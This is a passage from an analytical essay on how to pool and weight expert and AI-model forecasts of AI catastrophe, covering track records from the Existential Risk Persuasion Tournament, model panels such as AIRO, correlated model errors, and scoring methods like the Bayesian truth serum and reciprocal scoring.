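A useful track record takes a while to build. Himmelstein and colleagues used past results, psychological tests and demographics to predict forecasters' accuracy on later questions. After only 20 questions, past results predicted accuracy better than the tests did. In the first season, though, the best single predictor for the first 40 questions was how many forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they updated. After allowing for the added complexity, including past results did not clearly improve the first-season model until about 60 questions had resolved.

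With 80 resolved questions, the best model explained 57% of the differences in forecasters' later accuracy in the first season but only 35% in the second, where explaining 53% took 200 questions. After 80 questions, the average volunteer had made 203 forecasts and the average paid worker 34.

Weighting the crowd by estimated skill improved its forecasts on questions not used to set the weights. In the first season, weights from the most elaborate measure lowered the Brier score, which here runs from 0 to 2, from 0.271 to 0.238, an improvement of 12%. In the second season, they lowered it from 0.339 to 0.324, or 4%. Skill was more stable in the second season but the gain was smaller, so stable skill alone does not guarantee a large benefit. Different ways of measuring skill gave similar results, especially in the second season.

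Himmelstein and colleagues used only questions that resolved within months, and they leave open whether their results apply to other subjects. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) say that a sufficiently reliable score may require 100 or more questions that will resolve soon, which rules the method out for tournaments whose questions take many years to resolve. Weights for answers about AI catastrophe, like corrections to them, would have to be based on answers to other questions.

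### The XPT's first 38 outcomes

The XPT also asked participants about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the answers. The resolved questions covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. No other test on this scale has compared people's accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of AI catastrophe.

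In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate participant groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and these experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

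Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. That is more than five times the gap between the groups, so pooling forecasts helped far more than choosing the better group.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

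This result is a problem for track-record weighting. A no-change algorithm gives a catastrophe a probability of zero, and its record will be excellent until one happens. An organiser who weighted strictly by accuracy on these questions would have to give the algorithm at least as much influence as most participants. Nobody would accept that for AI catastrophe, which suggests that a good record on questions where little changes is weak evidence of skill at judging rare disruptions.

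The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on three benchmarks and in one competition. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
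| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The experts could have come closer because they generally expect their own field to advance quickly, which happened to be right about AI but was wrong about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts had predicted 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

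One way to decide how far the AI results should shift an organiser towards the experts is to treat the two groups as rival theories and apply Bayes' rule, which multiplies each theory's relative weight by the probability that group gave to what happened. On the Olympiad question, this multiplies the experts' weight relative to the other group's by 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. If the four outcomes were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65. But faster AI progress than expected lies behind all four, so Calleo's argument about related seeds applies. If the four count as only one question, the typical factor is about 2.8.

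The experts' median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 is 12%, and the other group's is 2.13%. Weighting the two equally gives 7.1%. Weighting the experts 2.8 to 1 gives 9.4%, and 65 to 1 gives 11.9%. Even a strong track record on AI would not take the result above 12%, because a weighted average cannot exceed the higher median. If both groups underestimated the risk, as they both underestimated AI progress, no weighting could correct the error.

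Knowing how fast AI will improve is also different from knowing whether it will kill people. The two are connected, since the median LEAP expert thought catastrophe five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. But someone could correctly predict the Olympiad result and still be wrong about what capable systems will do.

### Accuracy and views on risk

The institute also divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

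One reading is that weighting by track record would change nothing. The algebra supports this. If respondent i has log odds Lᵢ and weight wᵢ, then

weighted average of L = plain average of L + covariance(w, L) / average weight

The second term is zero when the weights are unrelated to the answers, and a weak relationship would matter little. If log odds have a standard deviation of 2 across respondents, and the weights have a standard deviation of half their average, a correlation of 0.1 between the two would shift the average log odds by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. That would raise a pooled 12% to about 13%. On this reading, an organiser may as well use equal weights.

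Alternatively, the test may be too weak to detect a correlation. It used 38 questions, fewer than the 60 that Himmelstein and colleagues needed before past performance clearly improved their first-season model. Errors in the accuracy scores also pull any real correlation towards zero. The participants were all fairly skilled, which leaves less difference in skill for a correlation to pick up, and the scores combine AI questions with questions on hydrogen prices and other subjects where expertise in AI is no help. The institute concludes only that short-run accuracy provides "limited evidence" so far about whose long-term assessments to trust.

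The second reading fits the evidence better, because the groups differed on the few questions closest to the subject. But it gives an organiser no weights to use today. A near-zero correlation in a weak test is a reason to keep equal weights for now, but it does not show that all respondents are equally reliable about AI catastrophe.

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. It includes:

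- **AI and the economy:** whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for early work on the dangers of advanced AI, affirms that artificial general intelligence exists; the date of the first publicly known advanced AI; US spending on computer research and development; labour force participation in rich countries; and the share of US output from software and information services.
- **Climate:** the rise in global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and the share of electricity from wind and sun.
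- **Global risks:** the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which both groups expected to be about two, and whether nuclear weapons cause significant casualties.

The Bostrom question separates the groups most clearly, since superforecasters gave it a probability of 1% and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91. The asymmetry is greater for the XPT's forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030, which both groups considered so unlikely that an organiser will learn almost nothing if it doesn't happen.

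The institute also hopes to learn whether people who are accurate over five to eight years view long-term risk differently from those who are accurate over shorter periods. Any track-record weight for 2100 assumes that accuracy over short periods indicates accuracy over longer ones, and this comparison would at least test that assumption.

### AI models as respondents

Two studies described earlier, one of pairs of AI forecasters and one of scoring rules, showed that AI models can supply the long track records that human experts lack. An analyst can therefore measure a model's bias and noise on ordinary questions.

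The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that uses models in place of a panel. AIRO opened in September 2026 and reports the unweighted median of probabilities collected from four leading models. It selects models by their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and takes no more than one per model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

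The definition of catastrophe is close to LEAP's, so the two sets of answers are roughly comparable.

| AI catastrophe by the end of | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. That median is the mean of the middle two answers, and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore agreed fairly closely, and Opus 5 was well below them. Weights that favoured Opus 5 would lower the pooled figure, but no set of weights could take it outside the models' range.

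The models' forecasts also change with assumptions about AI progress. The institute asked each model to forecast the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, and then to assume a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Under that assumption, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

To justify taking the models seriously, the institute cites their record on ForecastBench, its own benchmark. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark uses only questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. Some questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and others from databases of, for example, share prices or armed conflicts.

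In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test for a difference in overall accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, which means that a gap at least as large would appear 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms.

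The main caveat is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

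Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, questions what scores on market questions measure. Forecasters see the current market price, and none of the 527 that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 beat it by a statistically convincing margin. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, notes that professional forecasters still led individual bots on Metaculus.

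It hardly matters for weighting whether the best AI systems are slightly ahead of superforecasters or slightly behind, because either way both have a strong record on questions that resolve soon. In the XPT, such a record was unrelated to views on long-term risk. AIRO's 12.3% for 2100 is almost the same as the XPT specialists' 12% and nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13%, though the models answered four years later, with much more evidence of AI progress.

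### Correlated errors among models

A panel of models is useful only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Spiro measured each error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Between pairs of models, these errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3 and concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

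Three models that saw a question's answer in training would also make similar errors. To check for this, Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three got right with extreme confidence. The correlation was still 0.78.

The 0.77 correlation overstates how similar the models' reasoning is, because all forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters know that each of many events has a 30% chance, but their forecasts contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.9, since both forecasts look too low when an event happens and too high when it does not.

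Metaculus's community forecast, which allows a rough correction, had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If its error represents what nobody could have foreseen, removing it from the models' errors leaves a correlation of about 0.5. That is still higher than the human range, and some of the correlation probably comes from news that human forecasters could follow and the models could not.

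The correlation r determines how many independent respondents a panel of n is worth, by the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation between errors | Independent respondents in a panel of four | The most that any number of respondents could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (typical for people) | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 (models, rough correction) | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.77 (models, as Spiro measured it) | 1.2 | 1.3 |

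AIRO's models are newer than Spiro's, and their errors may be less alike. But all four came from two companies, which is another reason to expect them to share mistakes. Close agreement among three models on AI catastrophe by 2050 is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among three unconnected people.

All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by an average of 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. An organiser can measure a bias like this and remove it from forecasts of ordinary questions. But subtracting 12 points from a forecast of 6% would give a negative probability, and Spiro's data don't show how the bias behaves for events this rare.

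Some of the shared bias seems to come from people. Before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to err in the same subject areas as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. Five areas are thin evidence, but if the conclusion is right, models trained on the published surveys of AI risk may partly repeat them, and an organiser who pools AIRO's figures with those of human experts could count the same opinions twice.

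## The case for judging respondents without outcomes

Nobody can score answers about AI catastrophe against outcomes, so any track record has to come from other subjects. Some researchers instead score respondents against one another. They ask each person for their own answer and for a meta-prediction, a guess at what the other respondents will say. They can compare the answers with the meta-predictions as soon as the survey closes.

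Respondents' predictions of other people's answers, called meta-predictions, can reveal differences between respondents that their own answers don't. Suppose two respondents both give a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100. One is repeating the usual view among colleagues and so expects most people to say about 10%. The other has seen a worrying unpublished experiment and so expects most people to say less.

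### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the best-known scoring rule of this kind in 2004 and called it the Bayesian truth serum. It rewards people for honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Each respondent picks one answer from a list and predicts what share of the panel will pick each answer. A respondent who picks answer k scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

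Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who picked answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, yⱼ is this respondent's prediction of the share picking answer j, and α is a positive number that sets the weight of the second part.

The part before the plus sign is the information score, which is positive when an answer is more common than the panel predicted. The part after it is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction of the panel's answers and negative otherwise.

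For example, a large panel might answer yes or no to "Is there at least a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100?" Everyone initially thinks the evidence is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, 40% of the people who study it will conclude yes. If it is weak, 20% will. Yes is the minority answer in both cases.

By Bayes' rule, a person who concludes yes puts the chance of strong evidence at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%, and expects 33.3% of the panel to say yes. A person who concludes no puts that chance at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, and expects 28.6% to say yes. If the evidence is strong, 40% say yes and the geometric mean of the predictions is 30.4%. The information score is therefore ln(0.4/0.304), or 0.27, for a yes and −0.15 for a no. If the evidence is weak, the scores are −0.39 for a yes and 0.13 for a no.

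Nobody knows which case holds when they answer, so each person has to weigh the two by their own probabilities. Doing so gives these expected scores:

| What the person really thinks | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| No | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Both people do better by answering honestly, even the one who thinks yes and expects two thirds of the panel to disagree. A rule that rewarded people for agreeing with the majority would have pushed that person to say no.

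The reason is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who concludes yes expects more people to say yes than the rest of the panel does, and so expects yes to be surprisingly common. The information score for an answer equals the average amount by which hearing one more person give that answer would raise the other respondents' log probability of the truth. When the evidence is strong, one more yes would raise a yes-sayer's probability of strong evidence from 67% to 80% and a no-sayer's from 43% to 60%, and the average rise in log probability is again 0.27. To make that rise as large as possible, a respondent should give their real opinion, because it is the best evidence they have.

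The argument holds only if all respondents share a prior, so that they differ only in what they have privately learned or concluded. The organiser doesn't need to know the prior. Each respondent must also expect the others to be honest, and the panel must be so large that one person's answer hardly changes the shares.

The size requirement is a problem for expert panels. Probabilities would have to go into bands, such as 1% to 5%, before anyone could count the answers in each. If three of the XPT's 30 AI specialists chose the same band, each of them raised its count from two to three, which adds ln(1.5), or about 0.4, to their own information score. That is much larger than the gains from honesty in the table.

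The method seems to make people more honest in practice. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues that found this effect in online surveys. But dishonesty is probably a small part of the problem with estimates of AI catastrophe, since two honest experts can still differ by a factor of a hundred.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The same comparison can encourage honest answers and also help an organiser find the right one. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because Philadelphia is a large historic city. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to get it wrong. Yes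 therefore gets fewer votes than the panel predicted, so the rule chooses no.

Prelec and colleagues also show why stated probabilities alone cannot do this. They construct idealised versions of the Philadelphia question and of a question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In both, respondents reason perfectly from the same prior.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
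| Shared prior that the answer is yes | 58% | 33% |
| Share who would vote yes if yes were correct | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would vote yes if no were correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence that they are right | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence that they are right | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer, which is also correct | No | Yes |

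The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two cities, so any pooling rule that uses only those numbers gives both the same result. The mean probability of yes, for example, is 50% for each. Only the respondents' predictions of other people's votes differ.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with known answers: state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the market prices of twentieth-century artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which respondents also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. Errors fell most for state capitals, by 48%, but by only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions of the vote were close to an even split.

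The art price questions most resemble a question about a rare event. Respondents know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so each of them leans towards a low price, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once per person. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Shared knowledge that global catastrophes are rare could lower estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe in the same way.

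All 490 items, however, had an answer that at least some people could know or work out. Prelec and colleagues warn that if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. They recommend wording such questions as "Given current evidence, is it more likely or not that...". If 10% of a panel voted that an AI catastrophe will happen by 2100, and the panel had predicted that 5% would, the rule would choose yes. It can't turn the gap between the two percentages into a probability of, say, 8%, because it assumes that a large enough panel collectively knows the answer.

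### Finding the shared prior

*Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2024) shows how meta-predictions can also supply the starting point for extremizing, which the organiser otherwise has to guess. A respondent with no private evidence states the prior and has no reason to expect the others' average to differ from it. Someone with evidence of a higher risk expects the others to have found some of that evidence, but less of it, so they predict an average between their own answer and the prior. The prior is therefore the point where people's answers and their predictions of the average are equal.

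To find it, the organiser fits a straight line through the panel's pairs of numbers:

predicted average = intercept + slope × own answer

Setting the two sides equal to the same probability gives

prior = intercept / (1 − slope)

With an intercept of 0.01 and a slope of 0.6, the prior is 0.01/0.4, or 2.5%. On that line, a respondent who says 10% predicts an average of 7%, one who says 0.5% predicts 1.3%, and one who says 2.5% predicts 2.5%. The organiser then moves the panel's mean away from 2.5%, in log odds, by their chosen factor.

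Peker and Wilkening tested this on 908 true-or-false tasks about science, state capitals, art prices and American football, with 79 to 99 people answering each one. They took their factors of 2.5 and 3 from work by Baron and colleagues on extremizing the mean.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.190 |
| Mean moved away from 50%, factor 2.5 | 0.194 |
| Mean moved away from 50%, factor 3 | 0.201 |
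| Mean moved away from the estimated prior, factor 2.5 | 0.138 |
| Mean moved away from the estimated prior, factor 3 | 0.135 |
| Four other methods that use meta-predictions | 0.158 to 0.168 |

The estimated priors were mostly above 50%, because people tended to believe the statements they read. For 263 false statements, the mean was above 50%, so extremizing from 50% made the mean less accurate. Extremizing from the estimated prior instead moved the mean in the right direction for 223 of these, but in the wrong direction for 146 of the 415 true statements with a mean above 50%. The gains came from the science and state-capital tasks, and the method had no reliable advantage over extremizing from 50% on art prices or football.

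In the panel of five, one respondent can change the method's result from 8% to 69%. Suppose the five people's meta-predictions fall exactly on the line above, so that the estimated prior is 2.5%. The mean of their own predictions is 13.2%, and moving it away from 2.5% by a factor of 2.5 gives 69%. Without the person at 50%, the estimated prior would still be 2.5%, but the mean would be 4.0% and the result 8%.

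Estimating the prior is also harder near the ends of the scale. In two further tasks, which Peker and Wilkening excluded, the formula gave impossible priors of −136% and 104%. One of these tasks used the statement "Centimetres are a measure of length". Nearly everybody had answered close to 0% or 100%, so the points were too close together to determine a line. Most answers about AI catastrophe are also close to 0%, and an intercept of 0.005 instead of 0.01 would halve the estimated prior.

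The theory also assumes that the world is in one of two states, "good" or "bad", each with a fixed probability of the event. With three or more states, the line of answers can cross the line of predictions several times. Peker and Wilkening construct a three-state case in which their method moves the average the wrong way, though they think such cases are rare. Views about AI involve many more than two scenarios, so the theory's guarantee doesn't extend to them.

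### Checking whether a person's answers fit together

An organiser can learn something about a respondent without comparing them with the rest of the panel, by checking whether the respondent's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. An extinction caused by AI is also a catastrophe, so nobody should give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by 2050 can't exceed the chance by 2100. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%.

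Coherence weighting gives less influence to people whose answers break the rules of probability. The organiser asks several related questions, finds the nearest set of coherent answers, and uses the distance as a measure of carelessness. For example, a respondent might say 20% for an event and 60% for its absence, which should add up to 100%. The nearest coherent pair is 30% and 70%, which is 10 points away on each answer. The organiser can use the repaired 30%, give the respondent less weight, or do both. In a 2013 study led by Christopher Karvetski, doing both improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average.

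For rare events, correcting an expert's probabilities can do more harm than the original error. If someone gives 1% for catastrophe and 95% for no catastrophe, the total is 4 points short of 100%. Splitting the shortfall equally raises the 1% to 3%, so a small error in the larger number triples the estimated risk. Making the correction in log odds, or scaling both numbers up proportionally, would leave the estimate close to 1%, but the rules of probability don't determine which method to use.

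Bates's survey suggests that incoherence in answers about AI can be very large. The geometric mean of odds was equivalent to a probability of 23.2% for respondents' overall answers and 2.3% for the products of their answers for the six steps. The typical respondent's overall odds were about 13 times the odds implied by their own steps. Part of the gap could be legitimate, because a respondent may have thought a catastrophe could happen by a route outside the six steps. The rest is incoherence, but the comparison doesn't show whether the steps were too low or the overall answer too high.

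Coherence is also easy to achieve without knowing anything. A respondent who always answers 0% is coherent, and so is one who gives both extinction and catastrophe a 90% probability. A coherence test can catch careless respondents, but two thoughtful people who answer 1% and 30% will usually both pass.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used, rewards participants for predicting one another's answers. Karger and colleagues developed it for questions that nobody can resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into independent groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If the other group is skilled and working hard, a forecaster's best guess at its median should be their own best estimate of the truth.

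Karger and colleagues discuss several ways this can fail. One is that everyone settles on a lazy answer. If three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they all win by agreeing on 0, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Their remedy is to include at least one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent.

People may also leave out private information because they expect the other group not to have it. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large group someone will usually find it. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But an unpublished result inside an AI company is much harder to find. If each of 30 specialists had a 1% chance of hearing about it, the chance that none of them did would be 74%, and a participant who knew about it would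 score better by ignoring it. The Bayesian truth serum works better in this case because it rewards answers that are more common than expected.

Most of the evidence that reciprocal scoring works comes from a randomised experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, share prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, so more negative numbers are better.

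| Prize for | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the central forecast, reciprocal scoring worked as well as rewarding accuracy directly. It did somewhat worse on the whole range, including the values people gave a 5% or 95% chance of exceeding the truth. Those outer values are the most informative about unlikely events, which is a reason for caution about using the method on catastrophes. Another is that the forecasts concerned events less than a month away.

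In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method with two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters, who estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. The teams did not communicate with each other, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs, and the other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

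The forecasters agreed with each other but underestimated the death toll. Their median forecast was 280,000 American deaths in 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. An organiser could not have told from the reciprocal scores that both teams were too optimistic.

### What the XPT found

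*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argued for scoring people without outcomes on threats to humanity's survival, where outcomes come too late to help. It proposed scoring people on how well they predict others' judgements about long-range scenarios, and about which questions are informative, which explanations are insightful and which precautions would work. The XPT put part of this into practice. Its organisers are testing whether giving persuasive reasons and predicting others' forecasts well are early signs of reliability about the distant future. *The Extinction Tournament*, an online essay about the XPT, notes that incentives played a limited part and that the project relied mostly on people with good records to give honest impressions.

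The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Weighting respondents by this skill would therefore lower the pooled figure. For example, if the weights had a correlation of −0.3 with respondents' log odds, and the spreads were those used earlier to illustrate weights from track records, the pooled log odds would fall by 0.3 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.3, lowering a pooled probability of 12% to about 9%.

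One explanation is that people who understand how others think are also better judges of risk. If so, the low estimates deserve more weight. Some evidence suggests that people who are better at predicting others also tend to be more accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts for 2100.

But the pattern could also appear without any difference in judgement, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. The XPT's medians for AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% and 12%. If two participants each assumed that everyone agreed with them, one at 5% would miss the medians by about 3 and 7 points, and one at 50% would miss them by about 48 and 38 points. The participant at 50% would seem to understand other people less well, even if both were equally thoughtful about AI.

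Later results on short-run accuracy favour caution about using skill at predicting others as a substitute for accuracy. When the institute scored participants on the first 38 resolved questions, accuracy had almost no relationship with estimates of long-term risk, whereas participants who were better at predicting others tended to give lower estimates. If that skill were a good substitute, the two measures should have similar relationships with risk estimates, and they may yet do so when more questions resolve.

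### When a prediction about a panel passes for a probability

Readers can easily confuse meta-predictions with probabilities of events. The LEAP panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. On average, its experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality and 28% the slow one. The institute's summary at first presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

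A reader pointed out that the summary had left out the condition that the scenario only needs to be the best match of the three, and had wrongly described the respondents' answers as probabilities. A respondent who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario answers 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure. Similarly, if a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%.

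A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let p be a respondent's probability that the rapid scenario really is the closest match. Let a be the share of the panel that would choose it in that case, and b the share that would choose it anyway if another scenario fitted better. The expected share is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a respondent expects a to be 60% and b to be 10%, an answer of 23% implies that p is 26%. If the respondent expects 90% and 20%, the same answer implies that p is about 4%. The answer equals p for every value of p only when the respondent expects the panel to judge perfectly, with a at 100% and b at 0%.

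The institute has since corrected the wording, and the number is a legitimate meta-prediction. But it would be much more useful alongside each respondent's own probability, which this question didn't ask for, because Prelec's methods and the regression for the prior need both numbers from the same person.

### Errors that everyone shares

Comparing respondents with one another cannot expose a mistake they all make. Suppose everyone on a panel doubles the odds of catastrophe, both in their own answers and in their predictions of others' answers. At low probabilities, this roughly doubles every number in the regression. The slope stays at 0.6, the intercept rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and the estimated prior rises from 2.5% to 5%. A panel that really had a prior of 5% would produce the same regression line.

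In the XPT, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. A participant who said 5% was close to both groups and would have earned a good reciprocal score, while one who said 40% would have earned a poor one. AI systems did reach that standard, so the 40% answer had the better Brier score, 0.36 against 0.90. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same underestimation of AI progress on the test-score questions.

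The format of a question can also shift every answer at once. The XPT report describes a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. When a commenter raised this under the institute's announcement, an employee of the institute replied that the format probably had less effect on the tournament's participants, most of whom already had considered views or were fluent with probabilities. Even a much smaller effect would matter, and no score that compares people who all saw the same format can detect it.

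### Two camps

The assumption of a common prior is even harder to defend. The XPT's participants spent months reading each other's reasons, and the institute reports that few changed their minds. If they had shared a prior and differed only in what they knew, exchanging evidence should have brought them much closer together. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from different priors. The two groups also differed in background. According to another comment under the announcement, which quotes the report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

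The regression can go badly wrong in such a panel. Suppose half the members start from 0.5% and half from 20%, and nobody has learned anything since. Each camp expects most other people to agree with it, so the low camp predicts an average of 2% and the high camp predicts 15%. The line through these points has a slope of 0.67 and an intercept of 0.017, which gives an estimated prior of 5%, although nobody started from 5%.

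The panel's mean is 10.25%. Moving it away from 5% by a factor of 2.5 gives 27%, higher than any answer in the panel. The gap between the mean and the "prior" exists only because each camp misjudges the other, but the method treats it as if it came from evidence the panel had collectively found.

The methods also fail, though less noticeably, if the camps know each other's views well. Everyone then predicts the panel's answers correctly, so no answer is more popular than expected, and every information score is close to zero whether the respondent's view rests on careful research or on a guess. Months of discussion, or a published survey that everyone has read, can have this effect. A published survey also lets a participant earn a good reciprocal score by looking up its median.

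An organiser could apply the methods separately within each camp, where a common prior is more plausible. This could show which superforecasters and AI specialists had private information, and it would produce an estimate of each group's prior. But the organiser would still have two priors, and couldn't tell which is closer to the truth from either camp's predictions about the other.

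## The case against a single combined number

Every method so far assumes that respondents' answers contain some information about the risk of AI catastrophe. If they contain none, the best slope in the correction formula is 0, which discards the answers and leaves only the shift. The best shift is the log odds of the event's base rate. AI catastrophe, unlike rain or loan defaults, has no base rate, so an organiser who corrected every respondent perfectly would still have no figure to report.

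Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that published estimates of extinction risk are close to that case. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* appeared in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology.

### Reference class, theory and track record

A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, which form a reference class. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they use. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

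A forecaster can also reason from a validated theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technology and governance, for which no comparable theory exists.

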